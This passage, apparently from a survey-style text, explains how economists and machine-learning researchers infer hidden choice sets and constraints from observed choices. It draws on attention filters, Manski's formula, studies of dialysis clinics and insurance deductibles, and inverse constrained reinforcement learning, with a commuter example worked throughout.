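Masatlioglu and colleagues assume that the observer knows the feasible sets, but he may not. Suppose he lists b on every menu when b is permanently unavailable, and each menu contains at least one item the agent can have. Suppose also, for now, that the agent considers every available item.

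1. From each menu S, she takes the highest-ranked member of S \ b.
2. Form a new ordering ≻′ by moving b to the bottom of ≻ and leaving everything else in order.
3. Every menu contains something other than b, so the highest-ranked member of S under ≻′ is never b. It is the same item that she took in step 1.
4. So someone who could have b, but liked it least, would make exactly the same choices from every menu.

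A permanent block therefore causes no reversal, and comparing menus can't distinguish it from a low ranking. If the agent has limited attention, removing other items may still cause reversals, but removing the blocked item b won't, provided that an item she can't have doesn't affect what she notices.

This makes a reversal useful evidence about an item the agent never takes. Marketing researchers have often found that adding a *decoy*, an inferior version of one product, makes people switch to that product. Suppose a shopper takes x from {x, y} but y from {x, y, d}, where d is a worse version of y that she never buys. Removing d changes her choice, so if she has an attention filter, she considered d and preferred y to it. The reversal also suggests that she could have bought d. But the proviso about attention matters here, because a sold-out model still on display might have the same effect.

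When removing b never changes the agent's choice, the observer learns much less. Emenuga (2023), in *Filtering Down to Size*, describes consideration sets in which each item is either always considered when available or never considered. He calls this "independence of others" and shows that choices made this way can't cycle. An agent who has never heard of b fits this description, since she doesn't consider b on any menu. Her choices look like those of someone who can't have b or who likes b least.

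A morning with no car and no bus doesn't necessarily show whether a commuter dislikes the train or has no train to catch. It would if she had to travel, because she would then take any train that ran, even if it was the option she liked least. But she can usually stay at home, so the menu is really {train, stay at home} and the proof applies again. She would stay at home if the train didn't run, and also if it ran but she liked it less than staying at home.

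A block that comes and goes can cause reversals. Suppose the railway runs an early train only during bus strikes, but the observer has mistakenly copied the strike timetable for the whole year. The commuter likes the train best and the bus least, and considers every option available to her. She can take the car or the bus on ordinary mornings, and the car or the train during a strike. Her feasible sets are then identical to the consideration sets in the table for someone who likes the train best but overlooks it. She makes the same four choices, so the council sends her a leaflet about the train, even though she can't catch it on ordinary mornings. Her reversal was evidence only against a permanent block.

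### How much data it takes

A single reversal involves only two menus, but a complete analysis needs many more. With n items there are 2ⁿ − n − 1 menus of two or more, which means 4 menus for three items, 1,013 for ten and more than a million for twenty.

If some menus are missing, the observer may have to work out what the agent would have chosen from them. Suppose he has only these four records:

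c(wxyz) = w, c(wxz) = x, c(wxy) = y, c(xyz) = x

Removing y from the full menu changes the agent's choice from w to x, so w ≻ y. But she chose y from {w, x, y}, so she must have overlooked w there. She would still have chosen y without w, so c(xy) = y, although the observer never saw her choose from {x, y}. Removing z from {x, y, z} would therefore have changed her choice from x to y, so x ≻ z, which the observer would miss if he compared only the menus he had seen.

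Small experiments have the opposite problem, because the theory fits too many patterns of choice. With three items, only a removal from the full menu can cause a reversal, so the revealed preferences all have the same item on top and can't form a circle. The commuter's four choices therefore could not have refuted the attention filter. Carpentiere and Petralia (2025), in *Limited attention and models of choice*, report that with four items the theory fits 324 of the 864 possible patterns, counting patterns as one if they differ only in the items' names. They propose narrower versions that are easier to refute, including one in which the agent considers only the items that take the least effort to examine.

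People also choose differently on different days. In *A Random Attention Model*, Cattaneo, Ma and colleagues (2020) point out that a fixed consideration set would require an online shopper to use the same keyword, search engine and device every time. They instead let consideration sets vary at random and assume that removing an item from the menu never lowers the probability of any consideration set that doesn't include it.

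Suppose the commuter drives on 60 per cent of ordinary mornings but on only 20 per cent of strike mornings, taking the train on the other 80 per cent. The assumption implies that the share of mornings when she drives without considering the bus can't fall during a strike, so it is at most 20 per cent on ordinary mornings. She therefore considers the bus and still drives on at least 40 per cent of ordinary mornings, which means she prefers the car to the bus.

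*Attention Overload* offers a random version of the rival assumption, in which an item's chance of being considered never rises as the menu grows. The commuter drives on 60 per cent of ordinary mornings, so she considers the car on at least that many. The menu is smaller on strike mornings, so she considers the car on at least 60 per cent of those too. She drives on only 20 per cent of them, so on at least 40 per cent she must have considered the car and taken the train. She therefore prefers the train. The two assumptions still conflict after allowing for noise.

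Both calculations require the car to be the same alternative on both kinds of morning, and it may not be. A bus strike fills the roads, and she might take the train only because driving now takes eighty minutes. Cattaneo and colleagues don't count a change in price or quality as a change of menu, and suggest treating the same product under different conditions as separate alternatives. The observer could list "car in fifty minutes" and "car in eighty minutes" separately, but then the strike no longer produces a reversal, and he would need a strike morning with normal traffic to look for one.

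They tested their methods on a travel experiment by Wang and Zhu (2025), which varied the menus and afterwards asked the subjects to rank the modes of transport. A model that allows for different tastes and for the order of the list gave estimates close to these rankings. For each of the six pairs of modes, the estimated share of people who prefer one to the other did not differ significantly from the share who said so. This is encouraging, though a failure to find a difference is weaker evidence when the estimates are imprecise. The subjects also ranked the modes after choosing, so they may have adjusted their rankings to match their choices. When people in a group differ in both their tastes and their consideration sets, researchers usually use mixture models of the group's choices.

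Even without noise, different attention filters can explain the same choices, so the observer often can't recover the whole consideration set. Carpentiere and Petralia (2023), in *Identification of consideration sets from choice data*, infer unique consideration sets for certain ways of choosing in which the agent considers as few alternatives as possible. If she considers more than that, the sets they infer will be too small.

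Masatlioglu and colleagues suggest supplementing choice data with eye-tracking, records of what people view online, and surveys. One reliable survey answer could be enough to determine the commuter's ordering. If she says she prefers the train to the car, and she has an attention filter, her ordering is train ≻ car ≻ bus. She drives on ordinary mornings, so if the recorded menus are right, she overlooks the train on those mornings.

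## Estimating hidden choice sets from many people's choices

The methods in the last section use one agent's choices from several menus. The town council is more likely to have a travel survey that records one journey from each of several thousand commuters, but not what else each of them could have taken or thought of taking. A person's *choice set* is the set of alternatives she actually chose among, whatever excluded the others. The survey doesn't show whether a commuter's choice set included the train or, if it didn't, whether the cause was a constraint, unawareness or inattention. But because the survey covers many people in different circumstances, the observer can sometimes estimate how common each choice set is.

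### Manski's formula

Most of this work starts from a formula that the economist Charles Manski proposed in 1977. Let s_j be the share of people who choose alternative j. Let P(O) be the share whose choice set is O, and P(j | O) the share of those people who choose j. Then

s_j = Σ P(O) × P(j | O)

where the sum runs over every choice set O that contains j.

Suppose that everyone in a town prefers A, the train, to B, the car. Everyone has the car in their choice set, but only 30 per cent also have the train. Those 30 per cent all take the train, and the others drive:

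s_A = 0.3 × 1 = 0.3

s_B = 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 1 = 0.7

An observer who assumes that everyone chose between the two will conclude that 70 per cent of the town prefers driving, when nobody does. Other explanations fit the same shares:

| Share with both in their choice set | Share of those who prefer the train | Share taking the train |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 100% | 30% |
| 60% | 50% | 30% |
| 100% | 30% | 30% |

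The survey shows only that the first two columns multiply to 30 per cent. It doesn't show why the train is missing from a commuter's choice set. The railway may have sold season tickets to 30 per cent of commuters and turned the rest away, or it may have seats for everyone but only 30 per cent have heard of it. Every term in the formula has the same value in both cases.

One remedy is to find P(O) from another source. Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues (2021), in *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences*, list several studies that did this, including a study of ground coffee that used a survey of which brands people knew and a study of vending machines that used periodic stock records. Such data can separate constraint from ignorance, because stock records measure only what was available and awareness surveys measure only what people knew about.

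If the council learned that 30 per cent of commuters have the train in their choice set, it could interpret the shares correctly. If the train and the car were equally attractive overall, about half of those commuters would take the train, or 15 per cent of all commuters. The actual figure is 30 per cent, so the train is more attractive. In *Quantile Restrictions, Revealed Rankings, and the Limits of Multinomial Choice*, Komarova (2026) studies when this reasoning extends to more than two alternatives. It does if the probabilities of noticing each alternative balance in particular ways. Otherwise, opposite rankings can produce the same shares, even when the observer knows those probabilities.

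### Two variables that break the tie

Suppose the council has no such survey but can observe how people respond to changes in the fare. It subsidises the train until anyone who had it in their choice set would take it. If the share taking the train never rises above 30 per cent, the other 70 per cent must not have it in their choice sets. Bhattacharya and Martin (2026), in *Unobserved Consideration and Consumer Welfare*, make the same point about large subsidies in general. But the council can't learn from the subsidy what the 70 per cent would do if they had the train, because the fare doesn't affect their choices.

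Now suppose the fare stays the same and the railway releases more season tickets. The share of commuters taking the train rises from 30 to 36 per cent, so some must have wanted to take it before but had no ticket. But the tickets may have become available to another 6 per cent of commuters, all of whom used them, or to another 12 per cent, half of whom kept driving.

Agarwal and Somaini (2025), in *Demand Analysis under Latent Choice Constraints*, show that an observer can recover both preferences and choice sets with two variables, one that affects only preferences and one that affects only choice sets. For the train, these might be the fare and the length of the waiting list for season tickets. Each commuter has a highest fare she would pay and a longest waiting list at which the railway would still give her a ticket. She takes the train only if the fare and the list are both below her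 limits. Suppose the shares taking the train are:

| | Short waiting list | Long waiting list |
|---|---|---|
| Fare of £2 | 30% | 20% |
| Fare of £3 | 24% | 17% |

Raising the fare from £2 to £3 loses 6 per cent of the town when the list is short, but only 3 per cent when it is long. The difference, 30 − 24 − 20 + 17 = 3 per cent of the town, is the people who would pay £2 but not £3 and can get a ticket only when the list is short. The observer can repeat this subtraction across many fares and list lengths to work out how willingness to pay and access to the train vary together. Agarwal and Somaini extend the argument to any number of alternatives and allow preferences and choice sets to be related, as when a college tends to admit the applicants who are keenest on it.

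They also prove that the variable that shifts choice sets is necessary unless the researcher makes further assumptions. Without it, a low share could always result from either weak preferences or small choice sets, however much the other variable changes.

The weak point is the assumption that each variable affects either people's preferences or their available options, but not both. Agarwal and Somaini assume in their application that distance affects which clinic a patient prefers, but not which clinics are open to her. According to Barseghyan and colleagues, a study of English hospitals assumed the reverse, that distance affected which hospitals a doctor offered, but not which of them the patient liked best. Each assumption may suit its setting, but if distance affects both, the method will attribute some of one effect to the other, and researchers can't detect this error from the shares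 alone.

### Dialysis clinics in California

Agarwal and Somaini apply their method to patients starting dialysis, in which a machine cleans the blood of someone whose kidneys have failed. Patients usually attend a clinic three times a week for several hours, and each clinic has a limited number of machines and nurses. The data cover more than 40,000 patients who started treatment at about 550 California clinics between 2015 and 2018. They include the clinic each patient attended, but not which clinics would have refused that patient.

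Agarwal and Somaini use distance from the patient's home as the variable that affects preferences, and how far a clinic's patient numbers are above normal when she starts as the variable that affects choice sets. They use the difference from normal because expanding clinics have many patients and also admit many new ones. In the raw data, a clinic with more patients than its own average is slightly more likely to admit someone. When they measure crowding against each clinic's trend, the relationship reverses, and each extra patient lengthens the wait until the next admission by about 1.6 per cent. Patients also travel further when the clinics near their homes are unusually full.

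Manski's formula is hard to apply directly here because it sums over every possible choice set, and a patient with fourteen clinics nearby has 2¹⁴ = 16,384 of them. Agarwal and Somaini instead use a *Gibbs sampler*, a procedure that alternates between two easier problems. It draws plausible choice sets given a guess about preferences, then plausible preferences given those choice sets, and repeats until the distribution of the draws stabilizes.

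A patient's favourite clinic would accept her only an estimated 59.1 per cent of the time. A model that ignores this treats the largest clinics as the most desirable, although some of their patients would rather have gone elsewhere. A simpler correction, which treats crowding as something patients dislike, removes little of the error.

Patients might actually dislike crowded clinics, but Agarwal and Somaini argue that a patient choosing a clinic for the long term has little reason to care how full it is on her first day, because crowding in one year barely predicts crowding in the next (the correlation is 0.06). They also think full clinics are unlikely to make patients wait instead of refusing them, because a delay of even a few days can be dangerous.

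The response to crowding is good evidence of a constraint, since a clinic filling up doesn't make patients less aware of it. The figure of 59.1 per cent is harder to interpret, because in the general model a product "accepts" a person whenever it is in her choice set, for whatever reason. A college accepts an applicant by offering her a place, while a brand of computer accepts a shopper if she has seen an advertisement for it. The observer needs a variable that affects admission for the college, and one that affects awareness for the computer, such as how much advertising the shopper sees. The equations are otherwise the same, so the model covers both rationing and lack of information.

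The model can't fully separate the causes of limited choice sets. Some patients, for example, may have missed the clinic they would have preferred because nobody told them about it. Agarwal and Somaini say that breaking the result down by cause would require additional structure. Their method detects limited choice sets of every kind, but it identifies a cause only for the part of the limitation that responds to the chosen variable.

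### Uneven responses to a rival's price

In *What Do Consumers Consider Before They Choose?*, Abaluck and Adams-Prassl (2021) look for limited choice sets by examining how demand for one product responds to the attributes of another, such as its price. They don't need a separate variable that affects which products people consider without affecting their preferences.

Suppose a driver's insurance renews automatically unless she switches to a rival. If every customer compares the two policies, a small price increase should raise the other insurer's share by the same amount whichever insurer makes it, because either increase affects the same customers, those who are almost indifferent between the two policies.

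Now suppose that adding £10 to the renewal price raises the rival's share from 20 to 25 per cent, but adding £10 to the rival's price raises the current insurer's share by only 2 percentage points. One explanation is that the higher renewal price made some customers start comparing. Let μ be the share of customers who compare, and r the share of those who choose the rival, so that the rival's share is μ × r. If only the renewal price affects whether people compare, the 3-point difference between the two effects comes from the increase in μ. This is 3/20 of the rival's original share, so the number of customers who compare has risen by roughly 15 per cent.

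Barseghyan and colleagues summarise the assumptions behind the method:

- Choice sets form in a specified way. For example, people consider either the default alone or everything, or each product has its own chance of entering the set.
- Among people with the same observed characteristics, preferences and choice sets are independent.
- Every product has an attribute, such as price, that varies widely, affects how likely the product is to be in the choice set, and adds to or subtracts from its value separately from everything else.

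Bhattacharya and Martin challenge the last of these assumptions. They construct a market in which an extra pound of income is worth 1 + λ times as much to people when they choose the first of three products as when they choose either of the others. The responses between the first two products then differ by the same factor, even though everyone considers all three. If λ = 0.5, one response is 1.5 times as large as the other.

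Equal responses don't prove that people consider everything, either. In the insurance example, customers who never compare, whatever the price, don't respond to either increase. The remaining customers respond equally to both, so the test doesn't detect the customers who never compare.

If its assumptions hold, the test can therefore detect choice sets that change with prices, but it can't show why they change. Inattention is a natural explanation if the rival accepts every applicant. But a rival that refused some customers whenever the renewal price was low would produce the same asymmetry, so the observer would have to learn from the rival's terms whether it accepts everyone.

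### What insurance deductibles reveal

Barseghyan and colleagues assume less about choice sets and accept a less precise answer. They use *partial identification*, in which the data and assumptions narrow an unknown quantity to a range of values rather than a single value.

One method assumes only that choice sets have a minimum size. If everyone has at least three of five alternatives, at most two are missing, so each person chooses one of her three favourites. If 15 per cent of people choose some alternative, then at least 15 per cent must rank it among their top three. Similar inequalities hold for groups of alternatives, and together they limit which preferences could have produced the data. These limits hold whatever removed the missing alternatives, even if choice sets depend on preferences. With a minimum size of one, the inequalities rule out no preferences.

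The data, from an American insurer, cover 111,890 households that bought collision insurance for their cars between 1998 and 2007. Each household chose a *deductible*, the part of a claim it would pay itself, of $100, $200, $250, $500 or $1,000. A lower deductible has a higher annual premium.

About 15 per cent of households chose the $200 deductible, which is puzzling given the insurer's prices. Lowering the deductible from $250 to $200 cost exactly as much as lowering it from $200 to $100, but added half as much cover. Suppose each step costs $6 a year and the household has a 9 per cent chance of a claim. The first step saves it an average of 0.09 × $50 = $4.50 a year, and the second saves it $9. Paying for both steps is worthwhile, but paying for only the first is not. If each step cost $10, a household that cares only about average costs should keep the $250 deductible. Whatever each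 step costs, such a household should never choose $200, and the same holds for almost every household in the data at any plausible aversion to risk.

A household might still choose the $200 deductible if the better alternative was missing from its choice set. Other patterns suggest missing alternatives. For instance, high deductibles should be more popular among households that face higher prices and have a lower risk of a claim, but in some comparisons they were less popular.

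Barseghyan and colleagues conclude that only limited choice sets can explain the deductibles of at least 76 per cent of households, and that at least 11 per cent considered no more than three deductibles. Both figures require the extra assumption that the size of a household's choice set doesn't depend on its aversion to risk. They also assume that households weigh costs by their probabilities in the standard way. Someone who considered all five deductibles but reasoned badly, picking $200 because it seemed a sensible compromise, would wrongly count as having a limited choice set.

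The study doesn't separate constraint from inattention. Barseghyan and colleagues suggest that sales agents may have quoted different deductibles to different households. They also suggest that some households ruled out low deductibles because they couldn't afford the premium, or high ones because they couldn't have paid their part of a claim. All of these explanations produce the same inequalities.

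Allowing for limited choice sets changes what the data imply about preferences. Consider a 10 per cent chance of losing $1,000, which costs $100 on average. An earlier study of Israeli car insurance, which assumed that everyone considered every deductible, implied that a person with average risk aversion would pay $267 beyond that average loss to avoid the risk. Barseghyan and colleagues, who allow for limited choice sets, find that their data are consistent with any figure from $62 to $307. Some households that appear very cautious may not have had a high deductible in their choice sets.

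### When menus depend on preferences

Even an observer who knows everyone's menu can draw the wrong conclusions if people with different preferences receive different menus. *Random Utility Model with Endogenously Assigned Menus* (Wang, 2026) gives the example of a food-delivery platform with a sushi restaurant, a pizzeria and a new, expensive sushi restaurant that nobody orders from. Half of the users prefer sushi and half prefer pizza. The platform shows the new restaurant to 90 per cent of the sushi lovers but only 10 per cent of the pizza lovers.

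The cheaper sushi place gets orders from 10 per cent of users who see only the first two restaurants and 90 per cent of those who also see the expensive one. The rates differ because the two groups contain different people. The expensive restaurant has changed nobody's order, even though it looks like a very effective decoy. Wang proves that if menus depend on preferences, rational people who consider everything on their menus could produce any pattern of choices.

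Counting how many people saw each menu solves much of the problem. In the example, each menu went to half of the users:

1. Everyone saw both the cheaper sushi place and the pizzeria, so each order shows which of the two the user prefers. Those who ordered sushi make up 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 50 per cent of all users.
2. If everyone had seen all three restaurants, at most 50 per cent would have chosen the cheaper sushi place, because the rest prefer pizza to it.
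3. At least 45 per cent would have chosen it, because that many did so when all three were on their screens. The other 5 per cent never saw the expensive restaurant and might have preferred it.

Adding the expensive restaurant to everyone's menu would therefore leave the cheaper one's share between 45 and 50 per cent. Wang shows how to get exact figures by comparing several cities whose residents have different tastes, if the platform uses the same rule everywhere and bases it on what it expects each user to order. The method corrects for who receives which menu, but it can't detect inattention because it assumes that people consider everything they are shown.

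Experimenters can avoid this problem by controlling the menus. Aguiar, Boccardi and colleagues (2023), in *Random Utility and Limited Consideration*, collected 12,297 choices from 2,135 people in an online experiment that varied both the menu and the effort needed to consider the options. The choices did not fit a model in which people have different preferences but all consider the whole menu. They were compatible with a model in which each possible consideration set has a fixed weight, and the chance that a person uses a set depends on its weight relative to the other sets the menu allows.

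The researchers chose which options appeared on the screen, so any option a participant passed over was available to them. They can therefore attribute limited choice sets to inattention, which was not possible in the dialysis and insurance studies. Sales records lack this control, so applying the same statistical model to them would leave the cause unclear. The result also describes only the group and doesn't show what any one participant overlooked.

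### Past choices as a stand-in

Surveys often follow the same people over time. If a commuter has driven, taken the bus and cycled in the past month, all three were in her choice set at some point. Crawford, Griffith and Iaria (2020), in *A Survey of Preference Estimation with Unobserved Choice Set Heterogeneity*, call a collection of observed choices a *sufficient set* if it lies within the person's true choice set. If the commuter's choice set never changes, the observer can use everything she chose over the whole period. If it only grows, the observer can use only what she had chosen up to the day being studied. If a group of people face the same alternatives, the observer can also include what the others chose.

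The method relies on the *logit* model, the standard statistical model of choice, in which the odds of choosing the car over the bus are the same whether or not the train is also in the choice set. The observer can therefore estimate how people compare cars with buses from those who have used both, and can leave out the train without biasing the estimate. Including the train for someone who couldn't have taken it would bias the estimate, because each of her journeys would count as a rejection of the train.

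Guevara (2026), in *Consistent Estimation in Logit Models Using Historical Choices as Practical Consideration Set*, proves that using past choices in this way gives correct estimates in the long run if the logit model holds and each person's choice probabilities stay the same from one occasion to the next. Past choices over-represent the alternatives a person likes, but the correction this requires cancels out over many choices. Let P(i) be the probability that the person chooses alternative i, and m(i) the number of times they chose it in n choices. The correction for i is proportional to m(i)/P(i). As n grows, m(i) approaches n × P(i), so the correction approaches the same number for every alternative. In Guevara's simulations, five past choices were often sufficient, but the method failed when attributes such as price or journey time varied between occasions.

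This approach doesn't separate constraint from inattention or estimate how often choice sets are limited. Crawford and colleagues describe it as removing the choice set from the calculation. A commuter who drives every day adds no information, because her stand-in choice set contains only the car. A commuter who took the train last spring is more informative. She already knows about the train, so the observer can concentrate on whether she can still take it, thinks of it, or no longer likes it.

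### Measuring a loss without knowing the choice set

An observer can answer some questions without separating preferences from choice sets. Suppose the railway plans to raise its fare by £2 and the council wants to know how much compensation each commuter would need to be as well off as before. Bhattacharya and Martin show that the council can work this out from demand alone if the price change doesn't alter anyone's choice set.

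Under their formula for a single price increase, the share of people who need more than £a in compensation equals the share who would still take the train if the fare rose by £a and they received £a in extra income. Suppose 30 per cent take the train now, and 21 per cent would still take it after a £1 increase with £1 in compensation. Then 21 per cent need more than £1, another 9 per cent need at most £1, and 70 per cent need nothing. The 70 per cent may include people who dislike trains and people who have never heard of the line, but neither group loses anything when the fare rises.

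Bhattacharya and Martin also prove that, if choice sets stay fixed, any model in which people overlook some alternatives has an equivalent in which they consider every alternative but place a very low value on those same ones. The two models predict the same choices and the same compensation, so the council can estimate the harm from a higher fare without deciding between them. It can't estimate the benefit of a leaflet without deciding, because a leaflet would help only if people had overlooked the train.

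The result is weaker if people stop considering options that become too expensive, as online shoppers do when they filter out everything above a certain price. Bhattacharya and Martin show that the formula then understates the losses or, at best, gets them right. An observer who can bound how many people's choice sets shrink can also bound the error in the estimate.

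## Inferring constraints from sequences of actions

A commuter's satnav log records every turning she took on her way to work, whereas a travel survey records only that she drove. Each junction was a small choice, so one journey may contain dozens. If she leaves the main road just before a bridge and rejoins it just after, an observer has some reason to think she couldn't use the bridge, or believed she couldn't.

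Researchers in robotics and machine learning call a recorded sequence of an agent's states and actions a *demonstration*, even if the agent wasn't trying to demonstrate anything. *Reinforcement learning* starts from a reward, a number attached to each state and action, and searches for behaviour that maximises the total reward. *Inverse reinforcement learning* searches for a reward that would explain a given set of demonstrations.

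The inverse problem has too many solutions. If the reward is zero everywhere, all behaviour is equally good, so a reward of zero fits any demonstration. Researchers therefore add assumptions about how agents act. In a model that Brian Ziebart and colleagues proposed in 2008, an agent takes the path ξ with probability

P(ξ) = exp(R(ξ)) / Z

where R(ξ) is the total reward along the path and Z is the sum of exp(R) over every path open to the agent. The agent usually takes a good path but sometimes takes a worse one. Since Z includes only open paths, closing one path makes all the others more likely, and an observer can use this to look for constraints.

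*Inverse constrained reinforcement learning* infers the constraints on an agent from demonstrations of its behaviour. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) explains that several combinations of rewards and constraints may fit the same demonstrations, so researchers usually assume that the observer already knows the reward. This is reasonable for a delivery robot built to minimise distance, but less so for a commuter, whose preferences are much of what the observer wants to learn.

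### How the search for a constraint works

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, look for forbidden states, actions or features of the environment. They use "constraint" more broadly than an economist would. Their example is a general model of cars that allows speeds up to 500 km/h and acceleration up to 12 m/s². A particular car might never exceed 100 km/h because of a speed limit, and never accelerate faster than 4 m/s² because its engine can't. Scobee and Sastry count both limits as constraints, although the driver could break the speed limit.

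Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with a model in which nothing is forbidden, and use the known reward to calculate how likely the agent is to take each path.
2. For each candidate constraint, add up the probabilities of the paths it would rule out. Discard any candidate that would rule out a path the agent actually took.
3. Add the candidate with the largest total to the list of constraints.
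4. Recalculate the probabilities and repeat, until another constraint would barely improve the match between predicted and observed paths.

Choosing the largest total makes the demonstrations as probable as possible. If C is the set of constraints, the probability of N independent demonstrations is

P(demonstrations | C) = [exp(R(ξ₁)) × … × exp(R(ξ_N))] / Z(C)^N

The observer knows the reward and has seen the paths, so the numerator is fixed. A new constraint changes only the sum Z(C), and the best constraint reduces it the most without excluding any path the agent took.

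Adding constraints one at a time is faster than testing every combination, but it may miss the best one. Scobee and Sastry prove that after two additions, the chosen pair rules out at least 75 per cent as much probability as the best possible pair, and that for longer lists this guarantee never falls below about 63 per cent.

The stopping rule matters more, because if the observer allowed any set of constraints, the best fit would always be to forbid everything the agent didn't do. That amounts to supposing that the chosen action was the only feasible one, which fits any record. Scobee and Sastry measure the gap between the predicted and observed distributions of paths, and stop adding constraints when the next one would reduce the gap by less than a fixed threshold.

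### A short route that nobody takes

Suppose there are two routes from the commuter's house to the nursery, one 3 steps long and the other 5, and each step costs her one unit of reward. If both are open and she knows about both, then

P(short) = exp(−3) / (exp(−3) + exp(−5)) = 0.0498 / 0.0565 = 0.88

If the short route is open, the traveller should take the long one on only 11.9 per cent of her trips. If the short route is closed, she takes the long one every time. Each trip by the long route is therefore 1/0.119 = 8.4 times as probable if the short route is closed as if it is open. Ten such trips in a row are 8.4^10, or about 1.7 billion, times as probable.

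The short route may be closed to a commuter because a wall blocks it or because she has never heard of it. In either case, she takes the long route every time. Halpern and colleagues studied agents who, like the second commuter, have actions they haven't discovered. The table also includes two commuters who know the short route is open but enjoy the scenery on the long one.

| Explanation | Chance of the long route on one trip | Chance of ten long trips in a row |
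|---|---|---|
| Both routes open and known, only distance matters | 0.12 | 0.0000000006 |
| A wall blocks the short route | 1 | 1 |
| She has never heard of the short route | 1 | 1 |
| Both open and known, scenery worth 4 units | 0.88 | 0.28 |
| Both open and known, scenery worth 10 units | 0.9997 | 0.997 |

However many trips he sees, the observer can't tell whether the wall blocks the route or the commuter doesn't know the route exists, because both explanations predict the same paths. He has to rely on what he knew beforehand or on other kinds of evidence. He can hardly distinguish the wall from a strong liking for the scenery either. The figure of 1.7 billion to one compares a closed route with only one other explanation, that the route is open and the commuter cares only about distance.

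It also assumes that she made a new choice each morning. If she picked a route on the first day and has followed it out of habit since, the ten trips reflect one choice, and the evidence is only 8.4 to one.

### Trials on a grid and on people

Scobee and Sastry first tested the algorithm on a simulated grid of 81 cells, in which an agent tried to get from one bottom corner to the other by a short path. From 100 demonstrations, the algorithm correctly found constraints on states, actions and features. But it can detect a constraint only if the agent would probably have violated it otherwise, so it failed to find that the agent couldn't move diagonally up and to the left, a move that an agent heading for the bottom right would almost never want to make.

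In the second test, 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on the floor. Scobee and Sastry used recordings of people crossing the same space without the obstacle to estimate how people trade off distance, so they could attribute the change in paths to something new. The algorithm located the obstacle in the middle of the room but also marked three empty squares. This design avoids having to guess the reward, and an observer could do the same with a record of the commuter's journeys from before the bridge closed.

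The method cannot infer a constraint that the agent has violated even once. If the commuter drove over the bridge once in a year of avoiding it, the algorithm could never mark the bridge as forbidden. This is correct when the constraint is physical, such as a collapsed bridge, but wrong when it is a rule that she usually obeys.

Later researchers adapted the approach to continuous movement, where there are too many positions to test one by one. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020), an early example, builds on Scobee and Sastry's formulation. In *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) first learn from demonstrations how a robot moves. They then generate nearby paths that would have earned more reward and treat these as evidence of what is forbidden, so they need no examples of unsafe behaviour.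 The inference depends on the demonstrator having found the best path among those nearby. If the demonstrator had missed a better one, the method would mistake that for evidence of a constraint.

### Rewriting a constraint as a penalty

The last row of the table could also describe a commuter who doesn't care about scenery but dislikes something on the short route, such as a steep hill, by 10 units. She would take the short route about once in 3,000 trips, so her record would look like that of someone blocked by a wall.

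The resemblance is a general one. Suppose an agent maximises a reward r while keeping the total of some cost c below a limit. As Liu and colleagues explain, an observer can usually find a number λ such that the same behaviour maximises

r − λc

with no limit at all. The number λ acts as a price for each unit of cost. The first description says that certain behaviour is off the agent's list, and the second says that it is on the list but too expensive. In the terms used for the commuter, the first is a constraint and the second is a rejection, and one set of demonstrations may fit both.

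Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, examine when it is safe to ignore the difference between inferring a separate cost and inferring a single correction to the known reward. The correction is easier to learn, with an upper bound on the number of observations that is lower by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², where γ measures how much the agent values a reward one step later compared with the same reward now. If γ is 0.9, the factor is 100.

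Learning the separate cost takes more data because the observer has to work out which untaken actions would have earned the agent more reward than the ones it took. Those are the only actions that must have broken a constraint. If an action would have earned less, that alone explains why the agent didn't take it.

Inferring a cost takes more work than inferring a reward correction, but it helps when the environment changes. Yue and colleagues prove that an inferred cost still keeps an agent safe in the critical regions that the old and new environments share. A reward correction may not, because a change in the rewards or in where actions lead can cancel it out.

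Suppose the short route is flooded, and an observer records this as a penalty of 10 units, then builds a delivery robot that follows the corrected reward. The robot takes the long route until a customer offers a bonus worth 15 units for deliveries along the short one. The short route is now worth −3 − 10 + 15 = 2 and the long one −5, so the robot drives into the flood. If the observer had recorded the flood as a constraint, no bonus would have made the robot take the short route.

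The distinction therefore matters little for predicting the commuter's route next week, but it matters to a council that wants to know whether she would take the short route if the rewards for doing so were higher.

### Several tasks and several agents

A varied record may already contain the changes in reward needed to tell a constraint from a dislike. Suppose the commuter runs three kinds of errand, for which the short route would be better than the long one by 2, 7 and 12 units, ignoring any dislike of the hill. If she always takes the long route, a dislike of 10 units explains the first two errands but not the third, for which she should usually take the short route. To explain all three, her dislike would have to be well above 12. The observer must assume a stronger dislike each time she takes the long route despite a larger advantage to the short one, until a closed road becomes the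 more believable explanation. If she takes the short route even once, the road was open that day.

Liu and colleagues' survey includes a 2023 method that learns constraints from several tasks. Using several tasks helps because the agent goes to more places, whereas observing one task gives evidence only about barriers near the agent's best routes. But the agent may still be avoiding a route because it doesn't know the route exists. A commuter who has never heard of a short route won't take it on any errand, however much time it would save her.

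Records of several agents also help, because if people with opposite tastes all avoid the same spot, taste becomes a less likely explanation. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to infer both shared constraints and differing preferences. The simulated world is a small grid with grass, rocks and water. Half of the agents like walking on grass, the other half like rocks, and none can enter the water. The observer receives 20 paths without being told which type of agent produced each one.

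The algorithm alternates between estimating which paths belong together and estimating what each group prefers. It then marks a cell as forbidden if doing so makes all the paths together sufficiently more probable. In Shah and colleagues' example, it correctly marked the water, but it also marked several ordinary cells that neither type of agent had visited. Both types were heading for the same corner, so neither had a reason to enter some parts of the grid.

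Shah and colleagues report an average error of 0.027, against 0.25 for an earlier method based on Scobee and Sastry's approach. Separating the two types seems to contribute little to this improvement, though the argument from opposite tastes is sound. When the algorithm assumed that everyone had the same preferences, its average error over 50 runs was 0.0267, compared with 0.0233 when it allowed for two types. Both errors varied between runs by more than this difference.

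The argument also has a gap, because grass-lovers and rock-lovers may both hate getting wet. Once the algorithm forbids the water, no permitted path crosses it, so the paths don't show how much anyone would have disliked crossing it.

### Assuming the wrong choice set

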